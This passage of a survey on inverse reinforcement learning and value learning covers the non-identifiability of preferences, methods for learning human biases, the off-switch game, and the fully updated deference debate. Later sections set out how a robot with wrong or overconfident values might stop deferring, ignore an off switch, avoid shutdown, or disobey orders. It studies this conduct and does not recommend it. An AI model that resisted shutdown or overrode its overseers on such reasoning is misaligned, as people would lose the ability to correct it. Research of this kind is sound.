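2. A program that outputs π needs only a few more instructions to output a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, these are "pick the action with the highest reward" and "the reward is 1 if the action is the one in π, and 0 otherwise".
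3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than any compatible pair, including the simplest one.

The sensible pair also has an opposite that is about as simple, because describing it takes little more than two extra minus signs. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. In the example, the opposite pair describes a woman who prefers coffee and tries to get the drink she likes less, but fails at her desk out of habit. An assistant that used this pair would bring her coffee everywhere.

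These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if the operations that turn a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or into its opposite, add at most c to its complexity. They proved that in such a language the degenerate pairs are at most c more complex than the simplest compatible pair, and that any pair and its opposite differ in complexity by at most c. The definition assumes much of what the proof needs, but the assumption is mild, since ordinary languages can express these operations in a few lines. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

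Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest compatible ones, but they present this as a conjecture. They couldn't prove it without a formal definition of "sensible", and such a definition would probably solve the original problem. They offer several pieces of evidence:

- Biases are complicated in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of every such effect for every person. Under the degenerate pairs, a person is either never mistaken or equally mistaken all the time.
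- People disagree about what is rational. Researchers have found differences between cultures and within them, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive people's values from their behaviour for a very long time, and none has found one that others accept.

The sensible planner and reward function together classify each action as a mistake or not, and the table of behaviour does not contain this information. Unless some short rule can recover it from the table, the sensible pair must be more complex than the degenerate pairs. If there is such a rule, the evidence may show only that human behaviour is complex, since the shortest program that reproduces this behaviour might itself contain the sensible pair, which would then be as simple as any other. If the conjecture is true, a learner that prefers simplicity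 will favour the degenerate pairs over the sensible one. Even if it is false, the learner has no good reason to prefer the sensible pair to its opposite.

Conference reviewers were divided over *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). One complained that it made strong claims about people without any experiments. The theorems don't need experiments, since they hold for any policy, but the complaint has some force against the conjecture. Another reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and wanted more emphasis on simplicity. This reviewer also worried that the constant c in the draft might be large, which would make "among the simplest" a weak claim. A common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its program, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.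 The published paper gives no upper limit for c. The opposite pair is less vulnerable to this objection, because a program that minimises need not be longer than one that maximises.

Other definitions of simplicity don't seem to help. A learner could penalise slow programs, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. The learner could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would rule out all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a hybrid could then take their place, for example one that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

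### Bob the smoker

Two accounts of a person's values can make identical predictions, and then no observation will change their relative probability. The choice between them still matters, because an AI that maximised one set of values might behave very differently from an AI that maximised the other. Physicists can safely ignore a similar ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour either theory, but anyone who wants predictions can use whichever they like.

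Steinhardt and Evans give a more realistic example. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the health effects, or may believe he would go back to smoking whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of imagined circumstances. In their earlier example of 99 dull days, the theory that someone enjoyed a boring task predicted wrongly once a shortcut to her goal appeared. There may be no such test for Bob, so even unlimited data from random scenarios would not lead standard IRL to his true values.

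Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant should avoid promoting Bob's smoking, for example by not offering him cigarettes at random moments. They don't consider this paternalism, because the assistant would be following Bob's own values. Someone who thinks a person's values are whatever his choices reveal would disagree. Observing Bob for longer would not settle the argument, since both sides expect him to smoke. People who think Bob doesn't value smoking rely on their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this kind of insight is easy to turn into formal assumptions.

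A comment on the post about angels shows how a different error model could go wrong. People who try heroin tend to want more of it, so an AI might infer that people in general want heroin and that those who don't try it are making a mistake.

The same uncertainty affects judgements about manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes them buying the products and infers that they like what they bought. A person's complete policy includes what she would do after seeing any advertisement, but it does not show whether the advertisement informed her or overrode her preferences. That depends on which planner and reward function the learner has chosen, so the same purchase can either serve her values or be a mistake that the system caused.

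### What behaviour can establish

An observer can learn more from behaviour by assuming what the agent is trying to achieve. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who wants to predict what an AI system will do in a new environment. They assume that the AI chooses whatever it believes will produce the most utility, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed, and that the observer can see the utility the AI obtained.

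In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. An observer wants to predict which the AI would choose for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the existing data equally well. In one, B would work for 80 per cent of these patients and A for 20 per cent. In the other, B would work for 40 per cent and A for 80 per cent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict its choice.

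The data still provide some information. Without them, the success rate the AI expects from B minus the rate it expects from A could be anywhere from −1 to 1. With them, the difference must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the whole range lies above or below zero, and the observer can then rule out one of the treatments.

These limits depend on knowing the AI's goal. If the AI might be pursuing something other than the utility the observer measures, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the AI's past behaviour gives no information about its choice in the new environment. But suppose the observer assumes that whenever a treatment succeeds by the observer's measure, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it also succeeds by the AI's own. The difference must then lie between −0.64 and 0.82. This range is only slightly wider than before, so the data remain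 informative even though the observer doesn't know the AI's exact goal.

Bellot and colleagues take an agent's goal as given and ask what it will do next, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is given everything a person will do and has to infer her goal. The results suggest that behaviour can help predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, but only with some assumption that links its behaviour to its goals.

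### How people manage it

People judge one another's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to people too. If people reach similar conclusions from similar behaviour, they must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what counts as a value or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People's agreement is good evidence that many people share such assumptions, but it doesn't show that a machine could discover them by watching what people do.

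Asking people what they want gives the learner more behaviour to interpret, because a complete policy already includes everything a person would say in reply to any question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, notes that one of the simplest explanations treats people as always rational and what they say as another way of getting what they want. People often interpret a dishonest politician's speech this way. If Bob says he wishes he could stop smoking, the learner needs some reason to take this as a report of his values rather than an attempt to win sympathy.

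The learner could give more weight to some choices than to others. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to rely on what people choose after enough reflection, when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. The learner would then only have to predict what Bob would choose on reflection. But the claim that reflection reveals someone's values is itself a normative assumption, though a plausible one, and someone still has to decide how much reflection is enough and what may influence it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own values can change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. Steinhardt and Evans say that it remains difficult to turn the proposal into a practical and safe algorithm.

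Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to discount the future less when they state their preferences than when they act on them. If a person's preferences are the same in both cases, any difference between what she does and what she approves of must come from her biases. This comparison could reduce the number of normative assumptions a designer needs, but Martin expects some would remain. How much it would help is an empirical question. The comparison also could not detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

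Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern only behaviour, so evidence from inside the brain might seem more promising. They describe a poker player with a strong hand whose opponent has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that both players show their cards. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. These opposite goals lead to the same call.

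If the player were a computer program, someone could read its code to see whether it calculates its chance of winning from the cards and calls if this is above 50 per cent, or calculates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 per cent. Reading the code would distinguish them only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. The parts of a brain have no labels, so a researcher would have to decide what each one represents, such as whether Hadfield-Menell's pattern of neurons was anticipation of ice cream or the trigger for a tic. Brain data could still help by ruling out planners that do not match how the brain works.

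### Supplying the assumptions

In later work, Armstrong denies that the theorem makes it impossible to know what anyone wants. He thinks designers have to supply normative assumptions, and asks how many they would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough. Designers might tell the learner that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to think of options they have never seen. From these examples, the learner forms rough categories of preferences, beliefs and biases. It can then make proper use of psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, because its category of preferences roughly matches what their writers mean by "preference".

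In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate them. He argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias seem quite different from anchoring and from each other. Moral feelings about purity also share some brain machinery with disgust. The learner might then form categories that fit the examples but elsewhere differ from what people mean. Designers could correct the errors they notice, but new ones would appear in cases they had not labelled. A more intelligent learner would have the same problem, because the examples would not determine which categories its designers meant.

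The same two possibilities arise if the learner tries to copy how people understand each other. Armstrong imagines that the human mind contains a "Human Agency Interpreter", which works out what others want partly by projecting its owner's preferences onto them. If a few examples were enough to locate this interpreter, the learner could use it to interpret everyone. If it is mixed up with the rest of the brain, the learner would need to understand how people interpret one another before it could find the interpreter.

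There is some evidence for the optimistic scenario. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, a language model could often recognise when a rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias. Language models learn from human writing, including many discussions of bias, so they may have picked up some of the assumptions that people share. But the model could not reliably recognise every kind of bias, and the questions in the experiment had agreed answers. Bob's case is harder because thoughtful people may disagree about it. If a learner classified his smoking wrongly, its predictions could still be perfect, so its designers would have to find the error another way.

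## Learning people's biases from data

Nobody can list every human bias, so some researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data. They cannot separate values from mistakes using behaviour alone, so each method also needs a normative assumption. The methods differ mainly in the source of that assumption.

The simplest approach is to estimate only β, the Boltzmann model's measure of how reliably a person chooses. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) recommends fitting β to data separately for each type of feedback, since demonstrating a task may be much harder than comparing two options. In simulations and a user study, fitting β improved reward learning even when people had systematic biases, while overestimating their rationality could seriously harm it. But the method assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and the tea lover who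 takes coffee on 73 days out of 100 does not.

### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, the function that turns a person's reward function into her behaviour. They used a neural network modelled on value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies. The network takes a map of the environment and a reward function, and returns the probability of each action in each place. If programmers know the rewards, they can adjust the network until its output matches what the person did. Once they have a network they trust, they can keep it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

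Adjusting both from scratch doesn't work, because someone who maximises one reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two ways of adding information:

- *Known rewards.* Researchers give the learner the true reward functions for 7,000 tasks, and it trains the network on a person's behaviour in them. It then uses the network to infer her rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
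- *Near-rational start.* The learner gets no reward functions. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit a person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

With known rewards, the normative assumption comes from whoever says what the person wanted in the first 7,000 tasks. In a 2020 podcast interview with Rohin Shah, Filan suggested that experimenters could pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so by expected utility theory they are worth twice as much as one. This could work in a laboratory, but it would not help with Bob the smoker, because what he wants is in dispute. With a near-rational start, the normative assumption is that people's behaviour is close to optimal for their goals.

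Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, the assumption would not fit well for a woman who has a bad habit only at her desk.

They tested the method on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Some planned optimally, while others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would work. Each of these six types had a noise-free version, which always took the action that seemed best, and a noisy version, which followed the Boltzmann rule. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

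| How the learner modelled planning | Average score, noise-free people | Average score, noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned from a near-rational start | 87% | 86% |
| Network learned with neither | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner with no learned biases | 96% | 48% |

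Averaged over everyone, both learned networks beat both networks with a fixed assumption, but for noise-free people they did no better than the network trained to plan optimally. Learning corrected a bias most clearly for noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the network learned from known rewards scored about 99 per cent and the Boltzmann network about 76 per cent. The learned network that started out near-rational also scored about 76 per cent for these people, so trying to learn their bias did not improve its score.

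A neural network only approximates planning, which hurts its performance. The exact planner ignored people's biases but beat every network for all six kinds of noise-free people. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their results for noisy people are less clear, because the exact planner did very badly for some of them. An exact planner with a suitable noise model might have done well for those people too, and Shah said in the interview that anyone who assumed Boltzmann rationality could avoid the network and do better.

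Shah also said he was "not at all convinced" that the method would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. He had come to think that a model of human choice mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, which the Boltzmann model does. He was more hopeful about assistants that try to help and learn what people want along the way, by reading, asking questions and checking their plans. Watching people do the task would be only a small part of how they learn.

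### Inferring biases while giving advice

An assistant that makes suggestions can learn from how people respond to them. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), describe one that starts out knowing neither a person's reward function nor her biases. She makes all the decisions, but before each one the assistant suggests an action. In their model, she first thinks of an action a herself, then switches to the suggestion a′ with probability

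1 / (1 + exp(−β₂(Q(a′) − Q(a))))

Here Q is her own, possibly biased, estimate of an action's value, and β₂ measures how reliably she compares the two. The assistant uses her actions to update its probability for each combination of reward function and bias.

In one experiment, an assistant suggested sights to simulated people who were planning a day trip with 100 sights to choose from. About half of them had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If someone turns down a museum two kilometres away, she may be anchored to her route or dislike museums. Suggesting a museum 200 metres away would help to distinguish the two, and the assistant considers how informative its suggestions would be.

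Over 75 runs, from 18 interactions onwards, people with this assistant had significantly better trips than people who planned alone or had a program infer their preferences and decide for them. After 11 interactions, the assistant also beat versions that assumed everybody was anchored or that nobody was. In a second experiment, people managed a stock of three products but consistently over- or underestimated demand. They earned 124 on average by themselves, 166 with the best of the programs that decided for them, and 186 with advice. A program that knew their true reward function earned 188.

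De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to people's ability to turn down bad advice, rather than to more accurate inference. They ran the experiments only on simulated people and did not test what happens if the assistant's model of how people choose is wrong.

The normative assumption comes from the designers, who list the possible biases and reward functions. In the day trip experiment, the reward functions covered how interesting the sights were and what they cost, but not a dislike of long walks, so the assistant had to attribute a user's refusal to go far to either anchoring or a lack of interest in the sight. De Peuter and Kaski also tested an assistant that could change the trip itself, which let it bypass the anchoring. If the user dislikes long walks, such changes could override her preference.

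### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, model a person who starts with no idea what her actions are worth. She revises her estimates after each attempt and chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, using her current estimates. For each candidate reward function, the observer calculates how her estimates would have changed and how likely that would make her later actions. The normative assumption is that she comes to favour actions that turned out well by her own standards.

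In a version of one of their examples, a machine has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her presses are no evidence of which fruit she prefers. A newcomer may expect a button to give the same fruit again. If she gets an apple and presses the same button, she probably prefers apples. With the fruit she prefers worth 1, the other worth −1 and β = 1, she presses the same button again with probability 0.73 if she prefers apples and 0.27 if she prefers bananas. Her second press is then as informative as one choice of tea in the earlier example.

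Watching someone learn can also help an observer distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, a change that doesn't affect the behaviour of someone who already knows what every action is worth. A beginner's estimates include the added rewards only for actions she has tried, so the change can affect what she does next. Giles and Chan simulated four such reward functions. The observer could never tell them apart from the behaviour of a settled Boltzmann agent, but eventually became almost certain of the right one when watching a learning agent with β = 5.

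These gains depend on knowing that the person is learning. In a grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan had the observer treat a learning agent as settled, or a settled one as learning. After 181 attempts, the observer gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4 per cent it started with. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less harm. For one kind of learner, the probability was at least 20 per cent across a wide range of wrong settings.

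Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume less about how a person learns. Their weakest assumption about the film viewer is that her average loss shrinks towards zero. A system can then find her favourite genre by copying her latest choice. It repeats each of her mistakes one film later, so if a film's value is always between 0 and 1, the system's total loss is at most hers plus 1.

Under their stronger assumption, that she keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise while her estimates converge on the truth, a system can estimate the difference in value between two genres as

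ln(times she chose the first / times she chose the second) / β

If β is 1 and she has chosen 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, thrillers are worth about 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in such estimates. The limit shrinks with more data, but it is much looser if she rarely chooses some genres.

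Under both assumptions, a person's early choices may be mistakes, but the choices she settles on reflect her values. This is reasonable for choices of film, but it also implies that Bob, who has smoked for years, has learned that he likes smoking.

### How far ahead people look

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned model of planning on data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function and several policies that optimise it over different planning horizons, from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for drivers. A separate network then estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation, which provides an estimate of how far ahead people look at each moment.

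On new episodes, the method's most probable action matched what pedestrians did 64.7 per cent of the time and what drivers did 71.8 per cent of the time. The figures were 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard IRL method that assumes unlimited foresight, and 61.0 and 65.4 per cent for a version with foresight fixed at one distance, so letting foresight vary with the situation improved the predictions.

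The normative assumption is that what people want doesn't depend on how far ahead they look. The model can then attribute someone stepping out in front of a car to short foresight rather than a taste for danger. The inferred rewards changed less than the predictions did. They correlated with the standard method's rewards at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far from the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. This is mildly reassuring, but both methods could be wrong in the same way.

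Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. Pedestrians whose foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety, but the correlation was weak and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their score in the task. The foresight of more impulsive drivers changed more when they were near another vehicle, but this measure differed considerably between training runs.

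### Better predictions of human choice

The most accurate predictor in Kim and colleagues' comparison was a network trained to copy people's actions without inferring their values. It matched 68.9 per cent of pedestrians' actions and 79.4 per cent of drivers'.

Large language models have extended this approach to many more kinds of decision. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly all of these experiments. A value learner could use such a model to find systematic patterns that the Boltzmann rule misses, or to rule out planners that do not behave like people. But even excellent predictions of a person's choices do not identify which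 of those choices are mistakes.

Shah and colleagues' experiment shows that a learner's predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it infers values. They tested how well each learner predicted an optimal agent's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The network trained without known rewards or a near-rational start predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, more than any other learner, yet its inferred rewards were almost useless. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent, partly because several moves are often equally good, but its inferred rewards earned 98 per cent of the maximum.

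Language models might be more useful as a source of normative assumptions. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the models' predictions of people's choices between gambles were closer to expected value theory than to what people chose. People also tend to assume that others are rational, and the models' inferences from other people's decisions correlated highly with human ones. A value learner that relied on a language model might therefore interpret behaviour much as people do, but it could also share their tendency to take a mistake for a preference.

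## When the true values are not among the candidates

A learner can only settle on one of its candidate reward functions, whatever the source of its normative assumptions, and nobody expects its designers to think of everything people care about. This matters for safety because a main argument for assistance games is that a robot unsure of what people want will let them switch it off. That argument can fail if the robot is uncertain only among reward functions that are all wrong.

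### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

Suppose a woman doesn't care whether she drinks tea or coffee. She wants company, so she has whatever her colleague is having, and he has tea 60 per cent of the time. A reward function could express this, but the learner in the tea example has only two hypotheses, "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee". With β = 1, the chance that she takes tea is 73 per cent under the first hypothesis and 27 per cent under the second.

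Each tea raises the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of "prefers tea" by 1, and each coffee lowers it by 1. The expected change per choice is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

If she takes tea 30 times and coffee 20 times, the log odds add up to 10, so the learner ends up with odds of e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, that she prefers tea. An assistant that acted on this would bring tea to her desk, and she would no longer have a reason to go and join her colleague.

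In general, when every candidate is false, Bayesian updating favours the one that predicts least badly, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her actual behaviour and the candidate's predictions. This divergence is 0.04 for "prefers tea" and 0.24 for "prefers coffee", and the log odds grow by the difference, 0.2. Because the odds only compare the candidates with each other, they can become enormous even when neither predicts her behaviour well.

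Confidence can grow even if the candidates are equally bad. If the colleague were equally likely to choose either drink each time, the log odds would drift up and down at random. After 50 choices, there would be roughly an even chance that one drink was ahead by at least six purely by luck, which gives odds of 400 to 1 or more.

Estimating β doesn't solve the problem. With β at about 0.41, "prefers tea" predicts tea 60 per cent of the time, so the learner's forecasts are as good as they can be without knowing about the colleague. The same 50 choices then give odds of 58 to 1 that she prefers tea. The learner is less confident than before but still has the wrong explanation, and its predictions no longer reveal the error.

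### Why an uncertain robot would defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. Only she knows U. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

If she always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Since this is never less than U and never less than 0, the same is true on average:

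E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The left-hand side is the value the robot expects from deferring, and the right-hand side is the larger of the values it expects from acting and from switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better if the robot assigns nonzero probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −20. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average. Deferring is worth 6 on average, because the person would stop the action in the bad case. The table compares this robot with one whose candidates leave out the bad case. It also shows what happens if the robot models the person as giving the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time.

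| Robot's beliefs about U | Her assumed error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −20 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| +10 or −20 | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| +10 for certain | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| +10 for certain | 5% | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |

If the robot leaves out the −20 case, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a person who never errs. If it also thinks she might err, it prefers to act without asking. Her error rate hardly mattered when the robot considered both cases.

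Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version of the last two rows: a robot that is certain what the action is worth has no reason to prefer acting to deferring only if the person is perfectly rational. They also derived a formula for less certain robots. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring beats the next best option by

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

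π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast this probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her interventions being related to what she wants, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The second term is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random. The first term should be small for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler cannot usefully correct it.

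Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified were more willing to defer but less useful. They lost more usefulness when they had more actions to choose from.

### How a missing candidate undermines deference

The same reasoning gives the point at which a robot stops asking. Suppose it thinks that an action would benefit the person by a with probability p and otherwise harm her by b, and that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Deferring is better than acting as long as

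p / (1 − p) < (b / a) × (1 − ε) / ε

If the possible benefit and harm are equal and ε is 5 per cent, the robot defers until its odds reach 19 to 1. In the tea example, the expected log odds pass this point after 15 choices. The assistant would then bring tea unasked, although its confidence comes entirely from comparing two false hypotheses.

A robot can also stop deferring even when the true values are among its candidates. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 40.5 on average if her answer always reflects what she wants. But she might lie, deceive herself or be misheard, and if the chance that her answer is wrong exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob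 does better on average by booking without asking.

Neth points out that listening is different from deferring. If Alice's answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time, hearing her answer and then deciding is still worth 40 to Rob, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. More information never makes an ideally rational agent worse off on average, but this does little to help Alice if Rob can ignore her. The guarantee may not hold for robots that aren't ideally rational. Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case, a robot should avoid information because the evidence might mislead it. The same can be true under ordinary expected utility if the robot isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

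Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer when he has good reason to be confident, provided his prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to make robots safe without anyone having to specify human values correctly, and specifying the right prior over those values is presumably just as hard. Neth also argues that even if failures to defer were rare, a single one could be too many if the action is irreversible, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

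Positive results have needed strong conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four such conditions, an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. These include that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested what happens when the true values are missing from the candidates. In their simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward for each action is a weighted sum of its ten numerical features. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, while the robot infers the weights from her orders. When the robot used the right features, it learned to recognise her mistakes and earned more reward for her than a robot that always obeyed.

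Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed more often than they should have. Such a robot treats an order that makes sense only because of a missing feature as a mistake, so it overrules the person exactly when she is using information it lacks. Some of these robots did worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient, and those robots still eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

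A single programming error can also remove the true values from the candidates. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The risky option is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ, and the robot considers both values equally likely. But 10 per cent of robots have a sign error in their program and calculate the risky option's worth as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky option whatever it believes about θ, and no order from the person can change its choice.

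In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. This lowers her average by 2.5, more than she can make up in the other cases. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because a faulty robot expects more than 0 from carrying on, whichever value θ has. If programmers force the robot to obey the switch, she can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives her an average of 0.9.

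That solution works only until the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which she can use the switch. Programmers could reward it for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a robot without the error shut itself down. Carey also considers a reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down. The robot then has no strong reason to avoid the switch, but any small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it do so. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. He thinks designers could probably describe such a system as an assistance game, but that the robot's uncertainty about values cannot replace the module.

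### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended.

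The article describes an AI that thinks one of three utility functions is correct, with no outcome that does well on all three. It begins to pursue the first, and its programmers move towards the off switch. The AI concludes that the first was wrong and considers the other two equally likely. To put numbers on the example, suppose that a compromise would score 40 on whichever is correct. If the AI shuts down, the programmers, who know which one is correct, will take over and score 60. Guessing would score 95 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong, an average of 47.5, so shutting down is better than either compromising or guessing.

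But the AI can also avoid being shut down, learn which utility function is correct by observing people, and then score about 95. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people doesn't help. It was willing to shut down only because it expected people to act on the correct utility function, and if they do, the AI can learn from their behaviour which one that is. If people would act the same way whichever of two utility functions was correct, and the result were acceptable either way, a more capable AI could probably find something that scored better on both. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't help either, because the AI would maximise the average of the remaining utility functions.

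People have little need for an off switch if the AI ends up learning what they really want. But if it ends up with some other goal, Arbital argues that it will resist shutdown as much as an AI that had the wrong goal all along. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It will wait while it is unsure of the colour, but it can find out by asking, and no answer would lead it to consider a universe without paperclips. Once it knows the colour, it has no further use for people.

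The same article reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that having a machine search for human values is real progress over writing them down. He compared it to answering a request for the square root of a trillion-digit number with an algorithm that provably computes it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But he replied that if the rule leads to the wrong goal, having learned that goal doesn't make the AI any easier to switch off. Russell also maintained that an AI that starts from a weak prior and gradually converges would let people switch it off.

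Much of this dispute depends on whether the true values are among the candidates. If they are, and the AI's model of how people choose is also right, an AI that resists shutdown because it can do better is serving people's values, even if its resistance looks alarming. If they are not, further observation makes the AI more confident but no closer to the truth, as in the tea example. Russell's reply is strongest before the AI has learned much, when many candidates remain and people still have a large advantage, though the objection doesn't show how long that period would last.

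### Noticing that no candidate fits

A learner can check its predictions against the data as well as comparing its hypotheses with each other. In the tea example with β = 1, the learner is almost sure that the woman prefers tea, so it should expect about 37 teas in 50 choices. If its favoured hypothesis were true, she would take 30 or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time. This low probability is a warning that the odds of 22,000 to 1 don't provide, and more data would make it much clearer.

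Milli and colleagues built a robot that checks whether it is missing features. They proved that a robot acting on the weights that best fit the orders so far will obey a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one, provided the weights are bounded. A robot with the right features should therefore obey nearly every first order. Their robot obeyed ten orders without question and calculated, for each, whether it would have obeyed had that order come first. If it would often have disobeyed, it concluded that features were missing and kept obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

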